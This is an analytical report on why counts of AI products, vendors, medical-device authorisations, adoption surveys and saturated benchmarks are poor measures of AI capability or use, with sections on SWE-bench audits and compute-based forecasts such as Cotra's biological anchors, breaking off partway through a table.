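Facebook opened its Messenger app to chatbots in April 2016. PYMNTS reported 33,000 bots that September and 100,000 by Facebook's conference the following spring, and Fortune (2018) reported 300,000 a year later. Meanwhile, Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot* reported that bots could not handle 70% of requests without a person's help. The clothing retailer Everlane, one of the first partners, went back to email. The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) reported that Facebook had responded by scaling back the emphasis on machine learning. The number of bots then tripled, although Facebook was steering them towards less AI.

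It is hard to tell how much people used the Messenger bots. Facebook reported 2 billion messages a month between people and businesses in 2017 and 8 billion in 2018, but many businesses answered customers without a bot. According to Axios, more than 20 million businesses were responding to messages in 2017, about 200 times the number of bots. Facebook didn't say whether companies or users sent most of the 8 billion. GPT-1, one of the best systems of the day, came out a month after Facebook reported 300,000 bots and still needed extra training for each task.

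Amazon's voice assistant Alexa had a similar boom in "skills", small voice apps made mostly by outside developers. In January 2017, when there were about 7,000, the analytics company VoiceLabs found that 69% had at most one customer review. A person who tried a new skill had only a 3% chance of still using it in the second week. In September 2019, Amazon announced that the number of skills had passed 100,000, about fourteen times the 2017 count. GPT-2, released the same year, still answered few factual questions correctly.

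When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, it said that users had made more than 3 million custom GPTs in two months. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with written instructions and, optionally, uploaded files or links to other services. All of them ran on OpenAI's models, so the 3 million products did not make the best system more capable. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many people used them, but it reported in December 2025 that about a fifth of messages in the business version of ChatGPT went through a custom GPT or a project, a similar feature for organising work.

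The products of the four booms varied in usefulness. XCON, for example, was worth far more than most voice apps. But in each boom, a new kind of product had become easy to make or sell, and the count mainly reflected how many people tried to do so.

### Vendors with an AI label

A count of AI vendors also depends on which companies are labelled as such. The investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups labelled as AI companies for a report published in 2019. For about 40% of them, or roughly 1,100, it found no evidence that AI was important to what they sold. The companies had not necessarily misrepresented themselves, since others, such as the compilers of start-up directories, had applied many of the labels. But the companies had little reason to object, because MMC also found that start-ups with the label attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other software companies.

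The same thing happened with agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using software tools. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents had a real one. It said the rest were "agent washing", which means renaming existing chatbots, assistants and automation software as agents. Gartner did not publish the list, so outsiders can't check what it counted as a real agent, but even a generous definition would probably exclude most of the vendors.

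AI agents had real and quickly improving capabilities in early 2025, as METR's time horizons show, but most customers were not using them yet. In the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI reports for 2025, at least two-thirds of respondents reported no use of agents even in the functions where agents were most common, and the share using them at large scale was in single digits for nearly every function. The vendor count in mid-2025 therefore greatly overstated use, and it included so many renamed products that it was a poor measure of capability too.

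### Medical devices: authorised and used

Medicine offers a better test because a regulator decides which products go on the list and insurers record some of their use. Companies need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell software that diagnoses or treats disease. In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) found 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology.

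Yearly authorisations of AI-enabled devices rose long after the advances in image recognition that made them possible. The FDA authorised five such devices in 2012, the year of AlexNet, and six in 2015, when the best programs became better than a practised person at classifying ImageNet photographs. The number then climbed to 65 in 2018, 163 in 2022 and 335 in 2025. Developers still had to collect medical images, adapt the programs to read scans, test them and apply for authorisation, so one would expect a lag of about five years.

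The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices doesn't reflect more recent progress, because as of September 2026 it had no device that uses generative AI. The closest example in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) is a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The FDA gave it a breakthrough designation in March, which is a step short of authorisation. In 2024, when reasoning models arrived, authorisations grew by only 4%, from 225 to 235. The 2024 count is uncertain, because the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* puts it at 253.

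The count is also a poor sign of new abilities because about 96% of the devices came through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device may well be more accurate, but the application is based on similarity. Only 21 of the 1,614 devices went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence.

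The FDA compiles its list of AI-enabled medical devices from public information and says the list isn't meant to be exhaustive. A 2016 law also removed some software from the FDA's authority, including administrative programs and certain tools that advise doctors and let them check the reasoning behind the advice. A hospital could therefore use a lot of AI for paperwork without any of it appearing on the list.

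Insurance claims give a rough idea of how often doctors use the devices. *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched American claims from 2018 to 2023 for the billing codes of 11 AI services. Among about 16 million insured adults, doctors had used the services 14,133 times for 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. One service, which estimates from a heart scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, accounted for 75% of the uses.

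An earlier study, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found the same concentration in a much larger set of 11 billion claims. The list had more than 500 devices at the time, but only two uses of AI, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims.

Billed uses in Zhang and colleagues' data rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023, a 21-fold increase, while the number of authorised devices grew less than sixfold, from 153 to 865. Anyone judging by the device count would therefore have greatly overestimated how much doctors were using AI and underestimated how quickly that use was growing.

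Claims miss a lot of use, partly because most devices have no billing code of their own. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method leaves out software built into scanners and software that hospitals install on their own systems. A hospital that buys a program to move urgent scans to the front of the queue may never bill anyone for it. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists said they used AI in their work, a share too high for the claims to be anywhere near complete.

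Lack of payment limits some of the use that insurance claims record. AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* describes a study of 23 AI services that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had agreed to cover at some point between 2018 and 2023. Most claims that radiologists submitted for these services went unpaid, a problem that better algorithms would not solve.

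Authorisation is also weak evidence that patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and medical journals for every AI device cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Some manufacturers may hold unpublished evidence, and a tool that only measures an organ's volume hardly needs a mortality trial, but three in 1,357 is still very few for products sold as improving care.

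### Funded companies

Stanford HAI counts newly funded AI companies worldwide, using a database of private companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. It counted 3,499 in 2025, up 71% from about 2,050 in 2024. The ECI record, by contrast, rose more slowly in 2025 than in 2024.

Each newly funded company adds one to this count, whatever its size. Only 311 of the 3,499 companies counted were generative AI companies, yet generative AI companies, new and old, received almost half of all private AI investment. More than 80% of the year's funding rounds were under $50 million, while 28 were over $1 billion. OpenAI's $40 billion round did not add to the count because the company had been raising money for years. The count is a fair measure of how willing investors are to back new companies.

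### Surveys of adoption

Surveys ask about use directly, so they should avoid counting products that nobody wants. However, the answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is worded. Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025, and the table adds two other figures from about the same time. One comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyzes extra questions in the Census Bureau's business survey, and the other from McKinsey's survey, as reported by Stanford HAI.

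| Survey | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, firms | Share of firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, extra questions | The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Share of workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives | Firms that use AI, weighted by employees | 78% |
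| McKinsey, worldwide | Respondents whose organisation uses AI in at least one function | 88% |

Weighting by employment makes a big difference because firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the employees. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% unweighted and 56% weighted by employment.

Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are probably the main reason the surveys disagree, but the Census Bureau's data suggest that these differences leave much of the gap unexplained. Weighting by employees raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' survey. Much of the rest may come from other causes that Allen lists. Executives may know more about their firms' use of AI than whoever fills in a government form, or may feel pressure to report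 using it, and Census Bureau respondents may count only substantial use.

The wording of a survey question can change the result even when firms' behaviour stays the same. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month, so anyone who missed the change of wording could have credited the new model with a surge in adoption.

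The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the Census Bureau's survey with the European Union's, which lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. In Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. Applying the European pattern to American firms in early 2025 gives a predicted rate of 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found even with its new question. The St. Louis Fed's economists suspect that a list of named technologies reminds people of uses that one general question does not. If so, a large part of the apparent gap between American firms and the most advanced European ones comes from how the surveys ask about AI.

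Even a single publication can give several figures for generative AI use. Stanford HAI's chapter on the economy gives the share of organisations using it as 79% in the main text and 70% in the highlights. The chapter's comparison of countries reports that 28% of Americans use generative AI, while its discussion of the technology's value to consumers gives a figure of 56% for American adults.

A survey that keeps the same wording is still useful for following a trend. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that adoption stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, though it rose among firms with 20 or more employees. Capability seems to have followed a quite different trend, with the best ECI score rising by seven points over roughly the same period.

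Most workers and firms that use AI also use it in a limited way. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Among firms that had adopted AI, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Counts of users treat a worker who asks a chatbot for one email the same as a programmer who delegates a day's work to it.

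### The case for measuring deployment

The best argument for these counts is that capability may be the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to understand AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capability will. In one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients won't benefit much sooner unless testing also gets faster.

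Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish invention (developing new methods, such as large language models), innovation (developing products that use those methods) and adoption (deciding to use those products). Each moves at its own speed, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also consider electricity a normal technology, so the term does not rule out enormous effects.

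The evidence that AI is adopted slowly is mixed. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a free chatbot is much easier to adopt than a personal computer was in the 1980s, and surveys of daily use suggest that deeper changes are taking longer. Medicine provides better evidence of slow adoption. More than a decade after AlexNet, doctors billed about 7,000 uses of AI in one year among 16 million people.

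If the argument is right, it supports measures of use much more than counts of products. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, a product count measures innovation, and the FDA's list, the GPT Store and the Messenger bots all show how far innovation can run ahead of adoption. The measures answer different questions:

| Measure | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Apps, bots or custom GPTs on a platform | How easy is it to make one? |
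| Newly funded companies | How willing are investors to back new AI firms? |
| Authorised medical devices | How many products can doctors legally buy? |
| Insurance claims | How often do doctors use the services that insurers pay for? |
| Share of firms using AI | How far has AI spread among businesses, most of them small? |
| Share weighted by employees | How many people work somewhere that uses AI? |
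| Share of workers using AI | How many people use it in their own jobs? |
| Benchmarks and time horizons | What can the best systems do? |

Some important effects would not show up in adoption figures. An AI company that used its own models to automate its research could change the pace of the whole field, but it would still count as one firm that uses AI in a survey. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure this possibility directly by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects and having experts judge the results. In their first tests, the reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

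## Benchmark saturation as a sign of progress

Benchmark scores measure capability more directly than product counts do, and people often judge progress by how quickly models max out each new test. Stanford HAI reports that tests meant to stay challenging for years now saturate in months, meaning that the best scores get so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separates the models. In Epoch AI's podcast transcript *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Anson Ho says most benchmarks last months and the very good ones a year or two. These short lifespans are poor evidence that AI is advancing faster than before, though many people draw that conclusion and it may be true.

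### What decides how long a test lasts

The logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows why. It reaches 90% when slope × (capability − difficulty) is about 2.2, so

years to reach 90% = (difficulty + 2.2/slope − best capability at release) / yearly gain in capability

Only the last term is the pace of AI. The people who write the test determine the difficulty and the slope and choose when to release it.

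In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year. Suppose the best model improves at exactly that rate, and two groups each publish a test on the day it reaches a capability of 2.0. The questions in Test A are all slightly too hard for the model, while Test B has a wide mix of questions, many of them far too hard.

| Years after release | Best capability | Test A (difficulty 2.2, slope 8) | Test B (difficulty 3.0, slope 2) |
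|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 | 2.55 | 94% | 29% |
| 2 | 3.10 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 3 | 3.65 | 100% | 79% |
| 4 | 4.20 | 100% | 92% |

The tests look about equally hard on the first day. The best score passes 90% after ten months on Test A and after three years and ten months on Test B. The same models took both tests, but anyone who assumed that the tests were alike would conclude that AI was improving more than four times as fast on A as on B. The release date matters too. If the makers of Test B had waited two years to release it, the best model would have scored 55% on the first day and passed 90% in under two years.

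Nobody knows a new test's slope or difficulty until some models have done well on it. The Rosetta Stone paper warns that, for this reason, its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

Test makers may also be finding it harder to write tests that last. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), models solve the easy questions first, and many people can write more easy and medium questions, but far fewer can write ones that defeat the best models. If new tests are therefore only slightly too hard for current models, they will saturate sooner even if the pace of progress is constant.

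Rapid saturation is not new. Models passed GLUE's human baseline in just over a year, and took about as long to pass the expert baseline on GPQA, which came out in November 2023. By this measure, AI progressed about as fast in 2018 and 2019 as in 2024.

### Thousands of benchmarks, many of them neglected

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing for *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. The rest are of little use for measuring the speed of progress, because few researchers kept testing models on them.

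To study the shape of progress, the researchers kept benchmarks with at least five successive records spread over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks and 1,079 curves, since some benchmarks use several metrics. A program sorted the curves by shape:

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then nearly flat | 378 | 35% |
| Nearly flat, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

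Benchmark scores can level off because models have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. It is hard to tell which from the data. Ott and colleagues measured each improvement as a share of the distance between the first and last reported scores, so the last score always counts as the maximum, whether researchers abandoned the benchmark at 72% or models reached 99%.

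The curves that rise suddenly are a bigger problem for anyone who counts saturated benchmarks, because before the jump they looked as flat as the saturated ones. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is prone to unforeseen bursts, and they found no clear pattern that would predict them.

A simple count also gives a neglected benchmark the same weight as a famous one. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. The data came from the website Papers With Code, and the researchers estimated from a sample of 365 papers that the site held only about a third of the record results in the literature.

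### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of reliable differences between the best models. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the gap that chance could produce. For a score *s* on a test with *n* questions, the error is

√(*s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*)

The saturation index is e^(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the two models' scores divided by the combined error of those scores. The index is near 1 when the models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are far apart. A value of 0.7 or higher counts as high saturation.

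The usual formula for the error divides by *n*, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. This choice matters a lot for MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, which has about 12,000 questions. Stanford HAI lists a best score of 91.2% and a fifth-best of 88.6% on it in early 2026.

| Number of questions used in the formula | Noise, in percentage points | Index |
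|---|---|---|
| 1 (test size ignored) | 43 | 1.00 |
| 110 (the square root, as in the study) | 4.1 | 0.67 |
| 12,000 (the full test) | 0.4 | 0.00 |

The same scores can make MMLU-Pro look completely saturated or not saturated at all, depending on how saturation is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues tried the alternative calculations on all their benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only about a fifth stayed in the same category.

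This uncertainty affects the main result, that 29 of 60 language benchmarks had high saturation, 14 of them very high. The ranking is more reliable than the total. A benchmark can also count as highly saturated without being solved, because the index is high whenever the top models tie, even at a low score.

The saturated share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula assumes less noise for them. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age.

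Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how long public and private test sets last, although many people expect private ones, whose questions the makers keep secret, to last longer. They advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help, although they do show that it isn't a guarantee.

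### MMLU and GPQA

MMLU came out in 2020 and was useful for comparing the leading models for about four years. The best models already scored above 90% on it when *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) introduced a replacement. MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, has ten answer options per question instead of four. At first it separated models much better. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. By early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91% on MMLU-Pro.

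On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, o3 scored 88% in late 2024, and the best score in 2025 was 93%. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* says the test stayed useful for a remarkably long time but is clearly saturated.

The test's makers set its difficulty and slope, but errors in the answer key set the ceiling on scores. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted growth curves to record scores and estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. The GPQA estimate was too low by the end of 2025. The same method gave HumanEval, a coding test, a ceiling of 104%, which is impossible. Seven to ten records per test are too few to estimate a ceiling precisely.

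Small differences in the assumed ceiling greatly change how fast progress appears to be. The table uses ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the inverse of the logistic curve, where *p* is the GPQA score divided by an assumed ceiling. This calculation ignores the effect of lucky guesses.

| Assumed ceiling | Gain from 39% to 88% (to late 2024) | Gain from 88% to 93% (in 2025) | Second gain as a share of the first |
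|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 26% |
| 95% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 48% |
| 94% | 3.0 | 1.9 | 64% |

Progress on GPQA Diamond seems to have slowed by about three-quarters if its answer key is perfect, but by about a third if errors in the key limit scores to 94%. The yearly rise in the ECI record slowed by a quarter from 2024 to 2025. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a handful of wrong answers in the key could account for the whole disagreement.

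Stanford HAI reports error rates from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but these may not be error rates for the whole tests. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirm as faulty. On that reading, the GSM8K figure means that 21 questions were faulty, not 42% of the test. Models score above 90% on GSM8K, which would be very hard if 42% of the answers were wrong.

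### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified shows errors in both directions. It has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced it as a more reliable version of an earlier benchmark, after three engineers had reviewed each task.

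Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of a human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The best raw score in its leaderboard chart, meaning the share of tasks solved, was 76.8% in February 2026, with every model using the same simple agent software. Scores also depend on the software used. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records that scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its test set-up that month, without any change in the models.

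In the same month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting the score. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were limiting scores, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

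Some of the hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Another task's description covered one bug, but its tests checked three. If none of the 82 flawed tasks could be solved fairly, a model could not fairly score above about 84%.

Leaks, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three recited the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Anthropic has since reported scores above 90%, so its models must be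 passing tasks that the audit classed as flawed, either by guessing well or from memory.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark makes rivals, especially open-weight models, look better than they are. That is possible, but OpenAI's examples include its own models, and anyone can check the flawed tests. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added to scores.

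OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and the Center for AI Safety moved its public tracking to the new test. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a clear example of rapid saturation. OpenAI then audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human checks found 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

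If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of an 80% score must come from broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass, which raises scores. Others had tests that were too strict, which lowers scores. The two faults partly cancel out, so a plausible total can hide both.

### Humanity's Last Exam

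Phan and colleagues designed Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to stay difficult as models improved. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed its 2,500 questions, according to Epoch AI, and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The top score was 8% in early 2025 and, according to Stanford HAI, 38.3% by the end of that year. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

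The record rose by 30 points in 2025 and another 36 by November 2026. After the same conversion as for GPQA, the gains are 2.0 and 1.5. The second gain is larger in points because the logistic curve is steepest in the middle, where a given gain in capability adds more points than near the bottom. Tools also helped the later score, so the underlying gain was probably smaller still. On the ECI, by contrast, progress appears to have sped up from late 2025. A single benchmark can't settle whether progress is speeding up, even before it saturates.

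The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 68% on it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026), so most of the room for improvement was gone within months of the model's release. Removing bad questions should raise the highest achievable score, but it doesn't necessarily make a test harder.

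### Narrow training

Developers can also raise a score without a leak by training a model on problems that resemble the test. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specialised versions of Llama 4 to climb a leaderboard and possibly of training on test questions. Meta disputed this.

Comparing how models rank on different tests is one way to check for narrow training. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so a model that does well on one usually does well on others. This is reassuring, but Epoch warns that correlations tend to be higher when the tests cover several years of models, because newer models beat older ones on almost everything.

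Krakauer looked at models from shorter periods. A single common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from four models, so it is only tentative. If the drop is real, a top score on a mathematics test is now weaker evidence of other abilities than it was in 2023.

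### What full marks hide

Two models with perfect scores can still differ in ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs and several other institutes tested whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how it will do on hard ones. A judge model compared pairs of transcripts, all from correctly solved tasks, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict 16 models' scores on harder tasks.

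The predictions had 5.3 times less squared error than a baseline that assumed each new model was as good as the average model of the previous half-year. Looking only at the length and style of the transcripts did not help significantly. Hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science.

The method would keep a saturated test useful for longer, but it is least reliable when people need it most. It did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested in mathematics and science. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which solved problems in a new way, so the method missed the clearest acceleration in the record.

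### Scores and useful work

A system that gets full marks on a test may still be unable to do the related job. The gap is widest in robotics. Robots have nearly saturated RLBench, a software simulation, but they still fail at most household tasks. Stanford HAI reports success rates of 89.4% on RLBench and 12% on household tasks.

The gap is narrower for computer work. On OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday tasks across operating systems, the best score rose from 12% to 66.3%, within six points of human performance, though agents still fail about one try in three. In Hong's test of office work, even the models with the best ECI scores fell short.

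A model can do well on short questions and badly at work, partly because real jobs have many steps. Suppose that a job has ten steps, and that a mistake in any one of them spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job correctly 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 90% of the time. Real workers and agents catch some of their mistakes, so this example overstates the effect. Still, the last few points before a benchmark's ceiling can matter more than all the earlier ones, and a saturated test measures those points worst.

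Some newer tests are meant to measure work more directly. For GDPval, OpenAI has professionals write private tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers grade the results. *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends dropping at least one feature of the old tests, which used only text, had answers that were easy to grade, took little time, and covered things that human experts did better than AI. Such tests take more time and money to make. If developers follow this advice, they will probably make fewer new benchmarks, and the number of saturated ones could grow more slowly even if AI keeps improving at the same pace.

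## Forecasts built on proxies and how they turned out

Since the 1980s, people have used trends in computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. More recently, forecasters have also predicted scores on particular benchmarks a few months or years ahead. Many of these forecasts have come due, and they went wrong either because the proxy grew faster or slower than the forecaster assumed, or because it grew about as expected but capability did not keep pace.

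### Matching the speed of the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the human brain performs each second and extended the trend in computer speed until computers matched it. He predicted that human-level AI would arrive in about 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same approach and predicted the late 2020s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a study by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

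Computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed on schedule. He put it at roughly 10 trillion operations a second, and in 2008 IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed a quadrillion, a hundred times as many. Yet the program that won the 2010 ImageNet competition got 28% of photographs wrong, even when allowed five guesses for each. A computer as fast as a brain also needs a capable program, and training one takes far more computation than running it. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations to process a token, but its training took about 900 billion times as many.

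The AI Futures forecasters think the method has a surprisingly good record, because the dates Kurzweil and Legg gave have held up better than most people's guesses at the time would have. But the late 2020s aren't over, so those dates can only be compared with what people expect today. Those expectations rest partly on the same compute trends, which makes the agreement less impressive.

### Cotra's biological anchors: the compute needed

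In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on the compute needed to train a system rather than the speed of the brain. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Epoch AI describes compute in this framework as a proxy for when such AI will arrive.

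Cotra began by asking how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. For a neural network, the formula was

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations the model needs to do what a person does in one second. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the brain. *P* is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. *H*, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience the model needs before it can learn from the result. A model can learn to write a sensible sentence from very short stretches, but learning to run a long project might take stretches of months. *K* and α come from scaling laws and determine how many of these stretches the model needs.

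Cotra was least certain about the horizon, *H*, and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the choice of horizon alone can change the compute estimate by more than seven orders of magnitude. As a result, the median estimates ranged from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

Three of the six "anchors" were versions of this formula with different horizons. Cotra gave each anchor a probability of being about right.

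| Anchor | What sets the compute needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-scale network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network that learns from hours or days at a time | 30% |
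| Long horizon | A brain-scale network that learns from months or years at a time | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems computed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

Cotra estimated that our ancestors' nervous systems together performed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations a second, or about 10⁴¹ over a billion years of evolution. Nearly all of these operations took place in nematodes, which are tiny worms.

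Cotra also ruled out any amount of compute that developers had already used, reasoning that someone would have noticed if it were enough. She set the cutoff at about 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

### The compute affordable, and the date

The other half of the model estimated how much compute a developer could buy each year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the main inputs. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double every two and a half years after that until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output. Cotra also expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two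 to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

To get a date, divide the distance by the speed, both on a logarithmic scale:

years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available now) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the compute gap between the largest models of 2020 and Cotra's target at about twelve orders of magnitude. It says Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which would cover 2.8 of those orders of magnitude in five years. For later years, her rates multiply to only about 2.3-fold a year (1.3 each from spending, prices and algorithms), or about 0.35 orders of magnitude. The remaining 9.2 would take another 26 years, giving a date of 2051.

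This shortcut uses single numbers where Cotra used distributions, so its close match to the published result is partly luck. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040.

### The 2025 report card

In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Tom Davidson's 2023 model with Epoch AI's data. Davidson's model is a successor to Cotra's that also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and Alexander argues that most of Crox's grades apply to both. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Cotra and Davidson did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch estimates that efficiency triples each year,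 a 200% gain.

Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, about three times the expected rate of 3.6-fold. (By coincidence, the post also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of physical compute alone.) Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 of the difference, and the remaining factor of 1.3 is about what longer training runs would add.

Over five years, a threefold difference each year compounds to about 230-fold. The table shows how this changes the date in the simplified calculation.

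| Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude covered by 2025 | Year the twelfth is reached |
|---|---|---|
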